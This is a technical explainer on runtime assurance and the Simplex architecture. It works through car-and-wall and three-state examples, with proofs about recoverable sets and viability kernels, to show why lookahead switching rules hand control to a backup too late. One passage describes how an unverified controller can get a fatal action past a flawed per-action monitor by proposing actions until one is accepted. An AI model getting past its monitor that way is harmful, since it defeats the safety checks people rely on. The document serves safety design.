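# Why lookahead and forward-simulation switching policies fail to guarantee safety in runtime assurance

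## What does a runtime assurance system do, and what does its switching rule decide?

Runtime assurance is a method for running a machine under a controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor runs alongside this controller, and a switch gives control to a second, simpler controller when the monitor predicts harm. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft, cars, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms, and related designs are called safety filtering and shielding. The hard design decision is when to switch. Switching too early means the more capable first controller is hardly ever used, while switching too late means the simpler one can no longer save the machine.

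A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the parts of a runtime assurance system. The car is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state is its position and speed, and each control input (brake or accelerate) changes that state in a known way. The untrusted controller, U, is a high-performance controller, such as a neural network trained to cover the distance fast and stop with the bumper almost touching the wall. The backup controller, S, only brakes. Several times a second, the monitor applies its rule, the switching policy, to select U or S for the next step.

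U doesn't have to be software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), includes a human pilot among the possible primary controllers. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who presses the button of a morphine pump. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

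Learned controllers drive most of the current interest in runtime assurance. Verifying a controller means establishing that it meets its requirements, which is usually infeasible for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable progress on provably safe networks but judge that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often rule out a rigorous guarantee. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list more specific problems. A network's input may contain objects that were absent from its training data. Tiny malicious changes to the input can make the network confidently wrong. Its timing is also unreliable, because the hardware and software that run it are designed for good average response times and don't tightly bound the worst case. Nesti and colleagues treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and design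 the rest of the system accordingly.

The advantage of this arrangement is that if the monitor, the switch and the brakes are sound, the car stays off the wall whatever the network does, so a new version of the network needs no new proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property separation, and points out that learned components change far too often for anyone to re-certify the whole control loop each time. The same draft argues that one common way of certifying such systems loses this advantage. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the arrangement as a split between capability and authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions but may act on the physical system only while the monitor's conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime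 assurance does not replace the need for some prior confidence in the primary controller. If the network always floored the accelerator, for example, S would drive most of the time, and the car would be safe but gain little from having the network.

The arrangement descends from the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s to make software upgrades safer. Factories kept outdated software because a faulty new version could stop the plant. The usual protection, several identical computers voting on each output, didn't help, because upgrading a minority of them changes nothing and a buggy upgrade to the majority brings the system down. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed running the new code under the guard of a trusted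 safety controller. In their demonstration, audience members rewrote the software balancing an inverted pendulum while it ran, and their changes included bugs. Sha's later slogan was "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, reads it as a general recipe for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

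### The states of a car in front of a wall

In Hobbs and colleagues' model, the wall is at position 0 and the car is at position x1 ≤ 0, so the distance to the wall is −x1. The speed x2 is positive when the car moves towards the wall. The control input u is an acceleration from −1 (full braking) to 1. The unsafe set, B, contains the states that must never occur, which here are all states with x1 > 0.

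Being outside B is a weak property. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, to take their example, has not collided with anything. Full braking from speed x2 uses up x2²/2 units of road, so a car that is moving towards the wall can stop in time exactly when

−2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

A car that is standing still or moving away only needs x1 ≤ 0.

No manoeuvre can stop a car that fails this test from passing the wall. Let h be the left-hand side of the test. Under an acceleration u, h changes at the rate −2·x2·(1 + u). Since u cannot go below −1, h cannot increase while the car moves forward. If h is negative, it is therefore still negative when the car comes to rest. At rest h equals −2·x1, which is negative only on the far side of the wall.

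Suppose the backup S now brakes at half force instead of full force, for the passengers' comfort, and then holds the car still. This doubles its stopping distance to x2². Three cars are travelling at speed 3. The first has 10 units of road left, and S would stop it after 9. The second has 6 units left and would hit the wall under S, although full braking would stop it after 4.5. The third has 4 units left and would hit the wall even under full braking. None of the three has collided yet, so a monitor that only checks for collisions cannot distinguish them.

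A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set stays in it for as long as that controller acts. Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the plant and controller together, not of the plant alone. The set of states in front of the wall is not forward invariant under S, because a car moving fast enough will hit the wall even while braking.

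A recoverable set, R, is a set of safe states that is forward invariant under the backup controller. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) state this for a plant with finitely many states that moves in discrete steps. They write D(q, S) for the state that follows q when S acts for one step, and D(q, U) likewise for U. R is recoverable if it contains no state of B and D(q, S) lies in R for every q in R. A plant can have many recoverable sets, such as the very small set of parked positions in front of the wall. Any union of recoverable sets is also recoverable, because each state's successor under S stays in whichever set the state came from, so there is a unique largest one. For the half-force brakes, it consists of the states where the car is in front of the wall and either is not approaching it or satisfies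 −x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some permitted sequence of inputs avoids B forever, whether or not the backup S would choose it. For the car, this is the set that the test with h identifies. The kernel lies entirely outside B, and it contains every recoverable set because braking with S is a permitted sequence of inputs. The car with 6 units of road is in the kernel but outside the largest recoverable set, while the car with 4 units is outside the kernel but not yet in B. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues draw, the recovery manoeuvre is full braking, so the largest recoverable set equals the kernel. Their drawing therefore doesn't show the difference between the two sets, which matters for any imperfect backup.

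Papers in this literature define "safe" differently. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every state outside the failure set counts as safe, even if it inevitably leads to failure. Hobbs and colleagues do not call such states safe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the viability kernel the largest safe set. Whether the car with 4 units of road left counts as safe therefore depends on the definition. The meaning of "recoverable" also varies. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a recoverable state is one from which the backup brings the system into a chosen target set by a deadline.

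### The lookahead policy

With the sets in place, the switching rule takes one line. Miller and colleagues fix some set P of accepted states and define the P-lookahead policy by

π_P(q) = U if D(q, U) lies in P, and π_P(q) = S otherwise.

The monitor predicts the state that one more step of U would produce. If that state is in P, U acts; otherwise S acts. The rule has no memory, so U regains control at the first step where the predicted state is back in P. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design unlatched. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds.

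The popular version takes P to be every state outside B. Practical systems usually simulate the plant under U for more than one step, up to a horizon of a fixed number of seconds or steps, and switch if the simulated path touches B. Where the starting state or the model is uncertain, designers replace the single path with a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in within that time. In the one-step form, if a step is long, the car might pass through a thin barrier and end the step in clear road beyond it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) deals with this by recording any violation during the motion in the end state, so that the end state counts as a failure.

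The choice of P can change the monitor's decision in a single step. Suppose the car is 10 units from the wall at speed 2, and U commands full acceleration for one second. The car would then be 7.5 units from the wall at speed 3. Under the popular rule, the monitor allows this because the car would not have hit the wall. If P is the largest recoverable set for the half-force brakes, the monitor blocks the command because S would need 9 units to stop the car from speed 3. S then takes over at speed 2 and stops the car in 4 units.

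The popular test does not use S. The rule switches to the backup when the test fails, but the test does not account for the backup's braking distance. Miller and colleagues give a three-state plant on which the rule leads directly to a violation, and prove that this problem does not occur if P is a recoverable set containing the starting state.

Simplex began with the stricter rule. Sha allows a command that nobody can check for correctness to run, provided that the resulting state stays within the simple controller's stability margin. The Boeing 777 is the standard example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, and the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller is flying it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) call this envelope-based rule the traditional one.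 Recent work often uses the same kind of rule. For example, the filter in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* accepts an action when the next state lies in the recoverable set and otherwise applies the backup. The looser rule is probably popular because a list of collisions is easy to write down, whereas computing a recoverable set requires analyzing the plant and the backup together, which Miller and colleagues concede can be hard.

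### "Guarantee" and "viable"

A safety guarantee for a switching policy is a very strong claim. Miller and colleagues call a policy safe if the probability of ever entering B is zero, over runs of unlimited length. Their basic plant is deterministic, so a memoryless policy produces exactly one run from a given starting state, and the probability that this run enters B is either zero or one. Hobbs and colleagues likewise require an assured mechanism to keep the system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does.

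A low failure rate is different from a safety guarantee. Commercial aviation uses rates, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹, roughly one event in a billion flight hours, for a failure to count as "extremely improbable". The kernel in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* is also weaker than a guarantee, since it requires only that some policy avoid failure with high probability over a finite horizon. If a car stops short of the wall ten thousand times, crashes are rare under the conditions of those runs, but the switching rule could still fail in an untested case.

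The stronger claim depends on more assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system deviates significantly from that model. The monitor must also know the system's state, and the system must start in a state that the argument covers. Sha also requires, among other things, that faults in the complex software component cannot corrupt the simple one and that the simple one runs on time. This is why *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) objects to using one unqualified safety label for results that are proved formally under an abstraction, robust under bounded disturbances, or only shown empirically on hardware.

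The word "viable" causes a smaller confusion. In its technical sense, it describes states, and sets in which some permitted control law can keep the system forever. Hobbs and colleagues extend it to control actions, calling an action viable if it leaves a safe action available later. But papers on switching rules also use the word in its ordinary sense of "workable". Miller and colleagues write that some studies have shown switching on computed reachable sets to be "a viable strategy" for detecting collisions, then note in the next paragraph that such policies do not guarantee safety. These statements are consistent because a rule can work well in practice and still occasionally steer the car into a state that is not viable in the technical sense.

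## How can a rule that foresees no violation hand over control too late?

The popular lookahead rule checks only what happens under U, so it can let U take the plant to a state from which S can no longer avoid a violation. Miller and colleagues show this with a plant with only three states.

### A plant with three states

The plant starts in q0, and qB is the only unsafe state. Each controller moves the plant as follows:

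| Current state | Next state under U | Next state under S |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | q1 | q0 |
| q1 | qB | qB |

The one-step rule then produces this run:

1. In q0, the monitor computes D(q0, U) = q1. Since q1 is not in B, U acts and the plant moves to q1.
2. In q1, the monitor computes D(q1, U) = qB. Since qB is in B, the monitor rejects U and S acts.
3. D(q1, S) is also qB, so the plant enters the unsafe state with S in control.

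Both predictions were correct, and the monitor applied its rule correctly each time. The violation became unavoidable when the monitor did not switch to S in q0, where S could have held the plant forever. The set {q0} is recoverable and q1 lies outside the viability kernel, but the rule treats the two states alike because neither is in B. A log of the run would show a violation under S one step after a justified handover, so an investigator could easily blame S.

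Looking two steps ahead would solve the problem for this plant. The monitor would predict q1 and then qB, reject U in q0, and leave the plant there under S. But Miller and colleagues point out that a longer path from q1 to qB brings the failure back. Suppose that both controllers take the plant from q1 to q2 and so on through qn to qB. Starting in q0, U now needs n + 1 steps to reach qB. A monitor that looks k steps ahead therefore accepts U in q0 whenever k is at most n, and once the plant is in q1, switching to S can no longer keep it out of qB.

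So for every fixed k, k-step lookahead fails on the plant with n = k. For example, a hundred-step lookahead fails on a path of a hundred doomed states. The plant in this argument depends on k, so the argument doesn't rule out choosing a long enough horizon for a known plant.

### A car that brakes too late

Moving machines have such paths because they have inertia. Suppose a car coasts towards a wall at a constant 30 m/s (108 km/h). The backup controller can brake at 8 m/s², and the monitor continuously simulates the next second under U. The car covers 30 m in that second, so the simulated path first touches the wall when the car is 30 m away, and the monitor then switches to the backup.

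Stopping from 30 m/s takes 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 m. With only 30 m available, the car reaches the wall at a speed of

√(30² − 2 × 8 × 30) = √420 ≈ 20.5 m/s.

S brakes for about 1.2 seconds before the impact and removes just over half of the car's kinetic energy. To prevent the crash, S had to start braking at least 56.25 m from the wall. At that distance, the one-second simulation ended with the car still 26.25 m short of the wall, so the monitor left U in charge for another 0.875 seconds.

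Stopping within the remaining 30 m would have required a deceleration of 15 m/s², or about 1.5 g. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², a different backup would not have helped either. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. The definition accounts for the motion of the obstacles as well as that of the robot.

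In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) say that a monitor can't just check whether the next state is safe, because of inertia.

The rule fails at high speed because the car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it covers within the horizon grows only in proportion to speed. At 10 m/s, the same monitor would switch 10 m from the wall, and the same brakes would stop the car in 6.25 m. Tests run only at car-park speeds would therefore not reveal the failure.

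### Computation time and handover delay

The calculation above assumed no delay in the monitor or the brakes. Suppose the simulation takes 0.2 seconds and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to take hold. The car travels 15 m in that half second, brakes over the last 15 m and hits the wall at about 25.7 m/s. If the two delays added up to a full second, the car would hit the wall before S could slow it.

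Computation times this long do occur. Miller and colleagues timed their switching decisions on an ordinary quad-core processor. A simulation of one car following another took about a millisecond. A simulation of a single aircraft flying among obstacles took around 365 milliseconds, and a reachable-set computation for a formation of four followers took 876 milliseconds on average. The car in the example would travel 26 m in that time. The reachable-set code used a Python library, so a production version could presumably run much faster, but decisions clearly take longer to compute for more complex plants.

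A fixed time budget helps, as long as the computer keeps to it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a one-tenth-scale race car whose monitor computes a rough reachable set first and refines it while time remains. The embedded computer ran ordinary Linux rather than an operating system with guaranteed timing, and it missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines on average. In one setting with a budget of 25 milliseconds, the longest run in each trial averaged 31.6 milliseconds. At 1 m/s, the car travelled less than a centimetre during the overrun. A car at motorway speed would travel about 20 cm, which is still short compared with its braking distance, but an average doesn't bound the worst case. Mehmood and colleagues avoid the problem with a monitor that abandons any check that doesn't finish in time and follows a backup plan it approved earlier.

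Designers can also allow for delay by switching earlier. In *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, the monitor runs once every Δ seconds and switches if the system could leave its safe set within the next 2Δ seconds. The window is 2Δ because a danger that arises just after one check can go undetected for up to Δ, and S may then take up to another Δ to issue its first command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a similar technique, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin that depends on the length of a time step and on how fast the state can change.

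These margins compensate for delay but not for inertia. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, the SOTER margin for the car is a little over 6 m, but the car needs 56.25 m to brake. SOTER's safety proof therefore also requires the safe set to be forward invariant under S. The set of all positions in front of the wall doesn't meet this requirement. If a designer used that set with the 2Δ margin, the backup would take over before the car reached the wall, but too late to stop it.

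*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned simulators and their risks, raises the same concern about designs borrowed from software agents. It argues that before using such a design on a physical machine, engineers have to establish how quickly it responds relative to the physical hazard. A delay of a tenth of a second is harmless when an agent is about to send an email, but a car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time.

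### Three causes of a late handover

In the wall example, the handover comes too late only because the monitor's horizon is too short. A handover can also come too late because the monitor relied on a manoeuvre that S cannot perform, or because it predicted U's behaviour wrongly. These problems can occur separately or together, and a longer horizon addresses only the first.

A rule can correctly predict that no violation will occur within its horizon and still miss one that lies beyond it. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. Looking two squares ahead is enough for the robot to avoid one vat of acid, but not to detect that a nearby conveyor belt leads inescapably to another. A monitor with this horizon would therefore let the robot step onto the belt.

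Some designs guarantee safety only over a fixed number of steps. The shield in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), for example, uses a simulator of the game to check whether a game-playing agent's actions can start a safe path of length H. If no available action can, the shield returns control to the original agent, and the resulting policy still counts as "bounded safe" even though a violation is by then unavoidable.

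*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* acknowledges the same weakness in its race car, which can enter a state from which every path ends in a collision, even though the reachability algorithm has provable guarantees. Avoiding these inevitable collision states requires reasoning over an infinite horizon about both the vehicle's dynamics and how its surroundings will change, which is infeasible in practice. Thierry Fraichard, who works on robot motion safety at the French institute Inria, also stresses that a vehicle has limited time to decide and must reason over an appropriate horizon. The problem extends beyond runtime assurance. *A Short Paper About Motion Safety* evaluated several navigation schemes from real-world robots against three safety criteria, and every scheme violated at least one.

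A long horizon does not help if only U can perform the predicted escape. Suppose a stationary truck, rather than a wall, blocks the car's lane, and the next lane is free. U can steer but tends to swerve late, and S can only brake. The monitor simulates five seconds ahead, predicts that the car will pass the truck safely, and leaves U in control. At 40 m from the truck, the program running U freezes. The monitor detects this at once and switches to S, which needs 56.25 m to stop and hits the truck at about 16 m/s. The prediction was right when the monitor made it, and it covered the whole manoeuvre. But once the car was closer than 56.25 m to the truck, S could no longer stop in time, so the car's safety depended on U.

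Miller and colleagues' second example has this structure. It is the three-state plant with one change: U now leads from q1 back to q0, while S still leads from q1 to qB. The one-step rule accepts U in both states, and the plant alternates between them forever without a violation. Miller and colleagues use the example to make a different point, that a rule based on the recoverable set {q0} can be needlessly strict, since it would never let U act. But under the one-step rule, the plant is in q1 every second step, and only the untrusted controller can prevent a violation from there. If U fails in q1 even once, S takes the plant to qB.

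This dependence defeats the purpose of S, which is needed because nobody has proved U safe. *Towards Safe World Models* observes that an alarm alone is not runtime assurance, but from 56.25 m onwards the monitor is effectively only an alarm for the car approaching the truck.

The remaining cause is a wrong prediction of U. To predict one step, the monitor needs only the command U has just issued and a model of the plant. To predict further, it must also predict what U will command in later situations, and nobody has verified U's behaviour. A longer horizon therefore lets the monitor foresee later violations but makes its prediction depend more on U.

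Suppose the car in the wall example is 60 m from the wall at 30 m/s, but U can now brake as hard as S. The monitor runs every 0.2 seconds and simulates four seconds ahead. In the simulation, U starts braking immediately and stops the car 3.75 m short of the wall, so the monitor accepts. In reality, low sun shines into the camera and U doesn't brake. At the next check the car is 54 m away, still at full speed. The monitor switches to S, and the car hits the wall at 6 m/s. The horizon was long enough to cover the whole stop, and S could have stopped the car if it had taken over at the first check. But the prediction that U would brake was wrong, and by the next check, 0.2 seconds later, S no longer had enough room to stop.

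Camera-driven controllers are especially hard to predict, because the monitor would have to generate the images that the camera will record along the simulated path. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* says it is not clear how to do this. Its monitor instead assumes that U's current command stays fixed over the whole horizon. This assumption can err in either direction, although the paper regards it as making the results conservative. If U is steering towards a barrier but would correct in a moment, the monitor raises a false alarm. If U is driving straight but is about to turn into the barrier, the monitor predicts a clear path that the car won't follow. The monitor repeats the check 20 times a second, so it will catch the turn soon after it begins, but the car may by then be too close to the barrier to avoid it.

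U can also change over time. Mehmood and colleagues mention controllers that keep learning in the field, for which a prediction based on last week's behaviour may be out of date, and controllers that enter an infinite loop and return no command. An engineer may also install a new version. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves a bound on the probability of a violation that remains valid even if someone replaces U mid-run, because the monitor decides which actions are acceptable without using any information from U. A monitor that simulates U lacks this protection, since its forecast applies to only one version.

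Even a controller that never learns can get past a flawed check by trying again. The same draft describes a monitor that tests each proposed action separately and accepts a fatal one 5% of the time. Suppose every available action is fatal and U keeps proposing new ones until the monitor accepts. If the errors are independent, the monitor has a 40% chance of accepting a fatal action within ten proposals and a 92% chance within fifty. U doesn't need to be malicious, because many planners routinely propose another action after a rejection.

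SOTER avoids predicting U by using a reachable set that contains every state the system could reach under any controller. The only information the monitor needs about U is its range of possible commands. This makes the monitor conservative, because it must account for the worst possible command, even one U would never issue. *SOTER* notes that analyzing the actual controller would be more precise, but U would then no longer be a black box.

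### The exact condition for the one-step rule

If the prediction of U is perfect, we can state exactly when the one-step rule is safe. The result below follows from Miller and colleagues' definitions but is not one of their theorems. As before, U acts in state q if D(q, U) is outside B, and S acts otherwise. Call a safe state a dead end if D(q, U) and D(q, S) are both in B.

The one-step rule is safe if and only if the starting state is safe and the policy never reaches a dead end.

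To prove the "if" part, suppose the current state q is safe and not a dead end. If D(q, U) is outside B, then U acts and the next state is safe. If D(q, U) is in B, then S acts, and the next state is safe because D(q, S) must be outside B when q is not a dead end. Since the starting state is safe, every later state is safe by induction.

For the "only if" part, an unsafe starting state is already a violation. If the policy reaches a dead end, the next state is in B whichever controller acts. ∎

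In the original three-state plant, the policy goes from q0 to q1, which is a dead end, so the rule fails. In the version with the longer path, every state from q1 to qn is doomed, but only qn is a dead end. The condition therefore identifies the last state before the violation, not the state in which the mistake became irreversible. In the plant where U can return from q1 to q0, there is no dead end, so the rule is safe. Its safety depends entirely on perfect prediction, because S alone would fail in q1.

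The coasting car behaves like the plant with the longer path. Suppose the monitor now checks only once per second, so each step is one second, and the car starts 100 m from the wall. U takes it to 70 m, 40 m and then 10 m. At 40 m the car can no longer stop, but the rule still accepts U because the next position is short of the wall. The state at 10 m is a dead end because coasting would carry the car 30 m in the next second, and braking would still carry it 26 m.

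A designer can rarely verify the condition, because it depends on which states the policy reaches, and these depend on U. In a plant with N states, the run must repeat a state within N steps, so a finite simulation could check the condition, but only if the designer already knew what U does in every state along the way. The condition also changes with longer lookahead, because the monitor may hand over to S while U still has safe steps left.

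A designer who knows nothing about U has to exclude dead ends for every possible U and every safe starting state. This is possible exactly when S never leads from a safe state into B. If S did lead from some safe state into B, a U that issued the same command there would make that state a dead end. A robot on a grid meets this requirement if no square is a conveyor belt and S can always hold the robot on its current square. A car meets it only if its brakes can stop it from any speed at any distance from the wall.

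## Which states must the check accept for switching to be safe?

A car moving too fast too close to a wall can't brake in time, so a monitor that accepts every state in front of the wall will sometimes switch too late. The designer can instead accept only the states from which S can keep the plant safe by itself. Miller and colleagues prove that this is enough to make switching safe.

### Lookahead on a recoverable set

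According to their Proposition 1, the R-lookahead policy never enters B if R is a recoverable set that contains the starting state.

The proof is by induction. The plant starts in R. Suppose that it is in some state p of R after a number of steps. If U acts next, the policy has just checked that D(p, U) lies in R. If S acts next, D(p, S) lies in R because R is forward invariant under S. Either way the next state is in R, and R contains no state of B. ∎

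In the original three-state plant, R = {q0}. The monitor computes D(q0, U) = q1, finds that q1 is outside R, and keeps the plant in q0 under S. For the car with brakes of 8 m/s², R is the set of states in which the car is at least v²/16 metres from the wall, where v is its speed in m/s. The proposition guarantees safety only if the car starts in R, so it does not cover the case where an engineer turns the monitor on when the car is 40 m from the wall at 30 m/s.

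The proof uses nothing about U except its latest command, so it would still hold if someone replaced U with a new version between two steps. The demanding requirements all apply to S, R and the plant model, which engineers can study before the machine runs.

### The rule for real control periods

A real plant keeps moving between two checks. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, therefore split the test in two. Their monitor samples the state and U's command every Δt seconds, and U holds that command until the next sample. U stays in control only if

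- no state reachable during the coming period is in B, and
- every state reachable at the end of the period is in R.

The plant must be in R at the next check, at the end of the period, because S may have to take over then. Between checks, it may leave R as long as it stays out of B.

The safety proof follows the earlier one. Suppose the plant is in R at one sample. If both tests pass, the plant stays out of B for the whole period and is in R at the next sample. If either test fails, S takes over while the plant is still in R and keeps it safe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses the same condition for a neural network that regulates voltage in a small local power grid.

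With Δt = 0.1 seconds, the car coasting at 30 m/s travels 3 m between samples, and it must still have at least 56.25 m for braking at the next sample. The monitor therefore rejects U at the first sample with less than 59.25 m to go. The popular rule, with its one-second horizon, waited until 30 m remained.

The proof assumes that the decision takes no time, so S acts from the same state that the monitor sampled. Yang and colleagues allow the reachability computation to take up to a full period. If it took the full period, a car sampled at exactly 56.25 m would travel another 3 m before S began to brake, and would hit the wall at √48 ≈ 6.9 m/s. A designer has to start the prediction from the state in which S can first act. If the computation is too slow to run online, Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the states and commands into regions beforehand and storing a reachable set for each region.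 The lookup is fast, but each stored set has to cover a whole region, so the monitor will reject U more often.

### SOTER's rule, which needs no model of U

The control-period rule still requires U's current command, and it requires U to hold that command until the next check. The monitor in *SOTER* needs neither, because it allows for every command in U's range. It remembers which controller is in charge and works with two sets of states, φ_safe and a smaller set φ_safer inside it:

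- While U is in charge, the monitor applies the 2Δ test to φ_safe, where Δ is the time between checks.
- While S is in charge, the monitor returns control to U once the state is in φ_safer.

The name φ_safe is misleading, because the safety theorem requires this set to be forward invariant under S. If the set also excludes B, it is a recoverable set, and usually much smaller than the set of all states outside B. The theorem also requires that each controller run at least once every Δ seconds and that no permitted commands can take the plant from φ_safer out of φ_safe within 2Δ.

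The proof maintains a two-part invariant. While S is in control, the state is in φ_safe; while U is in control, no commands could take the plant out of φ_safe within the next Δ seconds. If a check made while U is in control finds that the plant cannot leave φ_safe within 2Δ, then at any moment before the next check the plant still cannot leave within Δ seconds, so the invariant holds. If the plant could leave within 2Δ, the monitor switches to S. Because the invariant held just before the check, the plant will stay in φ_safe for another Δ seconds whatever U has done, and S issues its first command within that time. When S hands control back to U, the state is in φ_safer, so the plant again cannot leave φ_safe within 2Δ.

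Suppose the car's U can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and Δ is 0.1 seconds. In the worst case the car accelerates for 0.2 seconds, covers about 6.1 m, reaches 30.6 m/s and then needs 58.5 m to brake. The monitor therefore switches once the distance is below about 64.6 m, roughly 5 m earlier than if U were known to be coasting. This small extra margin lets the monitor treat U as a black box. With Δ = 1 second, however, the car could reach 36 m/s before S acted, and the monitor would have to switch at 147 m. *SOTER* leaves the choice of Δ and φ_safer to the programmer.

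One more condition concerns performance and isn't used in the safety proof. From every state in φ_safe, S must eventually bring the plant into φ_safer and hold it there for at least Δ seconds, so that U gets control back. A backup that only brakes fails this condition, because the car may come to rest against the wall and stay there.

### What the stricter rule costs

In Miller and colleagues' second example, where only U can bring the plant back from q1, lookahead on the recoverable set {q0} never lets U act.

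Miller and colleagues measure the loss with a reward of 1 for each step in which U acts, multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The R-lookahead policy earns 0. Using U at every step never causes a violation and earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ = 0.99.

Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that their switching logic gives U the largest possible operating region, provided that the reachable sets are exact and the recoverable region is as large as it can be. The two claims can be reconciled because the papers compare the rule with different alternatives.

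A state belongs to the largest recoverable set exactly when the plant never enters B with S alone in control from that state. If the plant never enters B under S, the states it passes through form a recoverable set, and a plant that starts in a recoverable set stays there under S. So if a rule lets the plant leave the largest recoverable set, the plant will enter B unless U later acts to prevent it. Lookahead on the largest recoverable set is therefore as permissive as possible among rules that can safely hand over to S permanently at any moment, as Yang and colleagues say. The always-U policy in the second example cannot do this, because a failure of U in q1 is fatal.

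Never entering q1 looks like the right decision for an unverified controller, since the backup exists in case U fails. It is harder to defend rejecting U in states that S could easily handle, which the monitor does if the designer's R is much smaller than the largest one or the predicted reachable sets are too big. Miller and colleagues respond to both kinds of conservatism by learning the switching rule from simulated runs.

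### When a viable state is good enough

If the designer knows exactly what U does in every state, lookahead is safe on a larger class of sets. The result below follows from the same definitions, although Miller and colleagues do not state it.

Let P be a set that contains the starting state and no state in B. The P-lookahead policy is safe if, for every q in P, at least one of D(q, U) and D(q, S) is in P.

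To prove it, suppose that the plant is in a state q of P. If D(q, U) lies in P, then U acts and the plant stays in P. If D(q, U) lies outside P, then S acts, and D(q, S) must lie in P by assumption. The plant starts in P, so by induction it never leaves. ∎

Every recoverable set meets the assumption, since S always leads back into it. In the second example, P = {q0, q1} also meets it, because S can keep the system in q0 and U can return it from q1. Lookahead on this set accepts U at every step and earns the full 1/(1 − γ).

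The largest set that meets the assumption is V, the set of states from which some sequence of choices between U and S avoids B forever. From any state in V, the first choice in such a sequence leads to another state in V, so V meets the assumption. Any other P that meets it lies inside V, because the lookahead policy on P generates a sequence that avoids B. V is therefore the viability kernel of a plant with two permitted inputs, "do what U would do" and "do what S would do".

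Lookahead on V does not always maximize the use of U, because it uses U greedily. Suppose U leads from q0 to a state where only S is safe afterward, while S leads to a state where U is safe forever. The greedy policy uses U once and gets a return of 1. Using S for the first step and U afterward gets a return of γ/(1 − γ), which is higher whenever γ exceeds one half.

Lookahead on V also requires much more knowledge of U than Proposition 1, for which seeing U's current command is enough. The engineer must know at design time what U will do in every state of P from which S does not lead back. If someone installs a new U that leads from q1 to qB, the monitor in q1 will correctly predict the violation and reject U, but S will then cause the same violation. With the recoverable set {q0} instead of V, the new U would do no harm.

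The usual definition of viability counts every input that the plant permits, including inputs that neither controller uses. Lookahead on that kernel can fail even if the monitor predicts U perfectly. Take the original three-state plant, where both controllers lead from q1 to qB, and add a third input that leads from q1 back to q0. The state q1 is now viable, so the kernel is {q0, q1}. The policy then fails as before:

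1. In q0, the monitor computes D(q0, U) = q1. This is in the kernel, so U acts.
2. In q1, the monitor computes D(q1, U) = qB. This is outside the kernel, so S acts.
3. S takes the plant to qB.

The third input would have kept the plant safe, but no controller issues it. A car can fail in the same way if S brakes at only half force. A monitor that checks whether the state is in the kernel accepts a speed of 3 with 6 units of road left, because full braking could still stop the car. If U then accelerates and the monitor switches to S, the car hits the wall at a speed of about 1.7.

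The designer can fix this by changing S. From every state in the kernel, some permitted input keeps the system in the kernel. A backup that always picks such an input makes the whole kernel a recoverable set, so Proposition 1 applies again. Shielding, as Miller and colleagues describe it, uses the same principle and allows a transition if some policy can ensure safety from the resulting state. But such a backup may have to be far more complicated than one that only brakes, and Sha's case for the Simplex architecture depends on the backup being simple enough to trust.

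### How engineers compute a recoverable set

For a plant with finitely many states, a simple computation finds the largest recoverable set. It starts with every state outside B, deletes each state from which S leads out of the remaining set, and repeats until there are none left to delete. In the second example, the first round deletes q1 because S leads from there to qB, but q0 stays because S holds the plant there. This is a form of backward reachability, since it works back from B to every state from which S would end there. Deleting a state only when every permitted input leads out of the remaining set would give the viability kernel instead.

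The recoverable set is hard to compute when there are many states. Miller and colleagues' cruise-control scenario, with one car following another, has four variables. A coarse grid with ten values for each variable would have 10⁴ states, which any computer can handle. Their scenario with four followers behind a leader has 30 variables, and the same coarse grid would have 10³⁰ states. They derived a recoverable set by hand for the cruise-control scenario. In the others they used all states outside B, which they knew did not guarantee safety.

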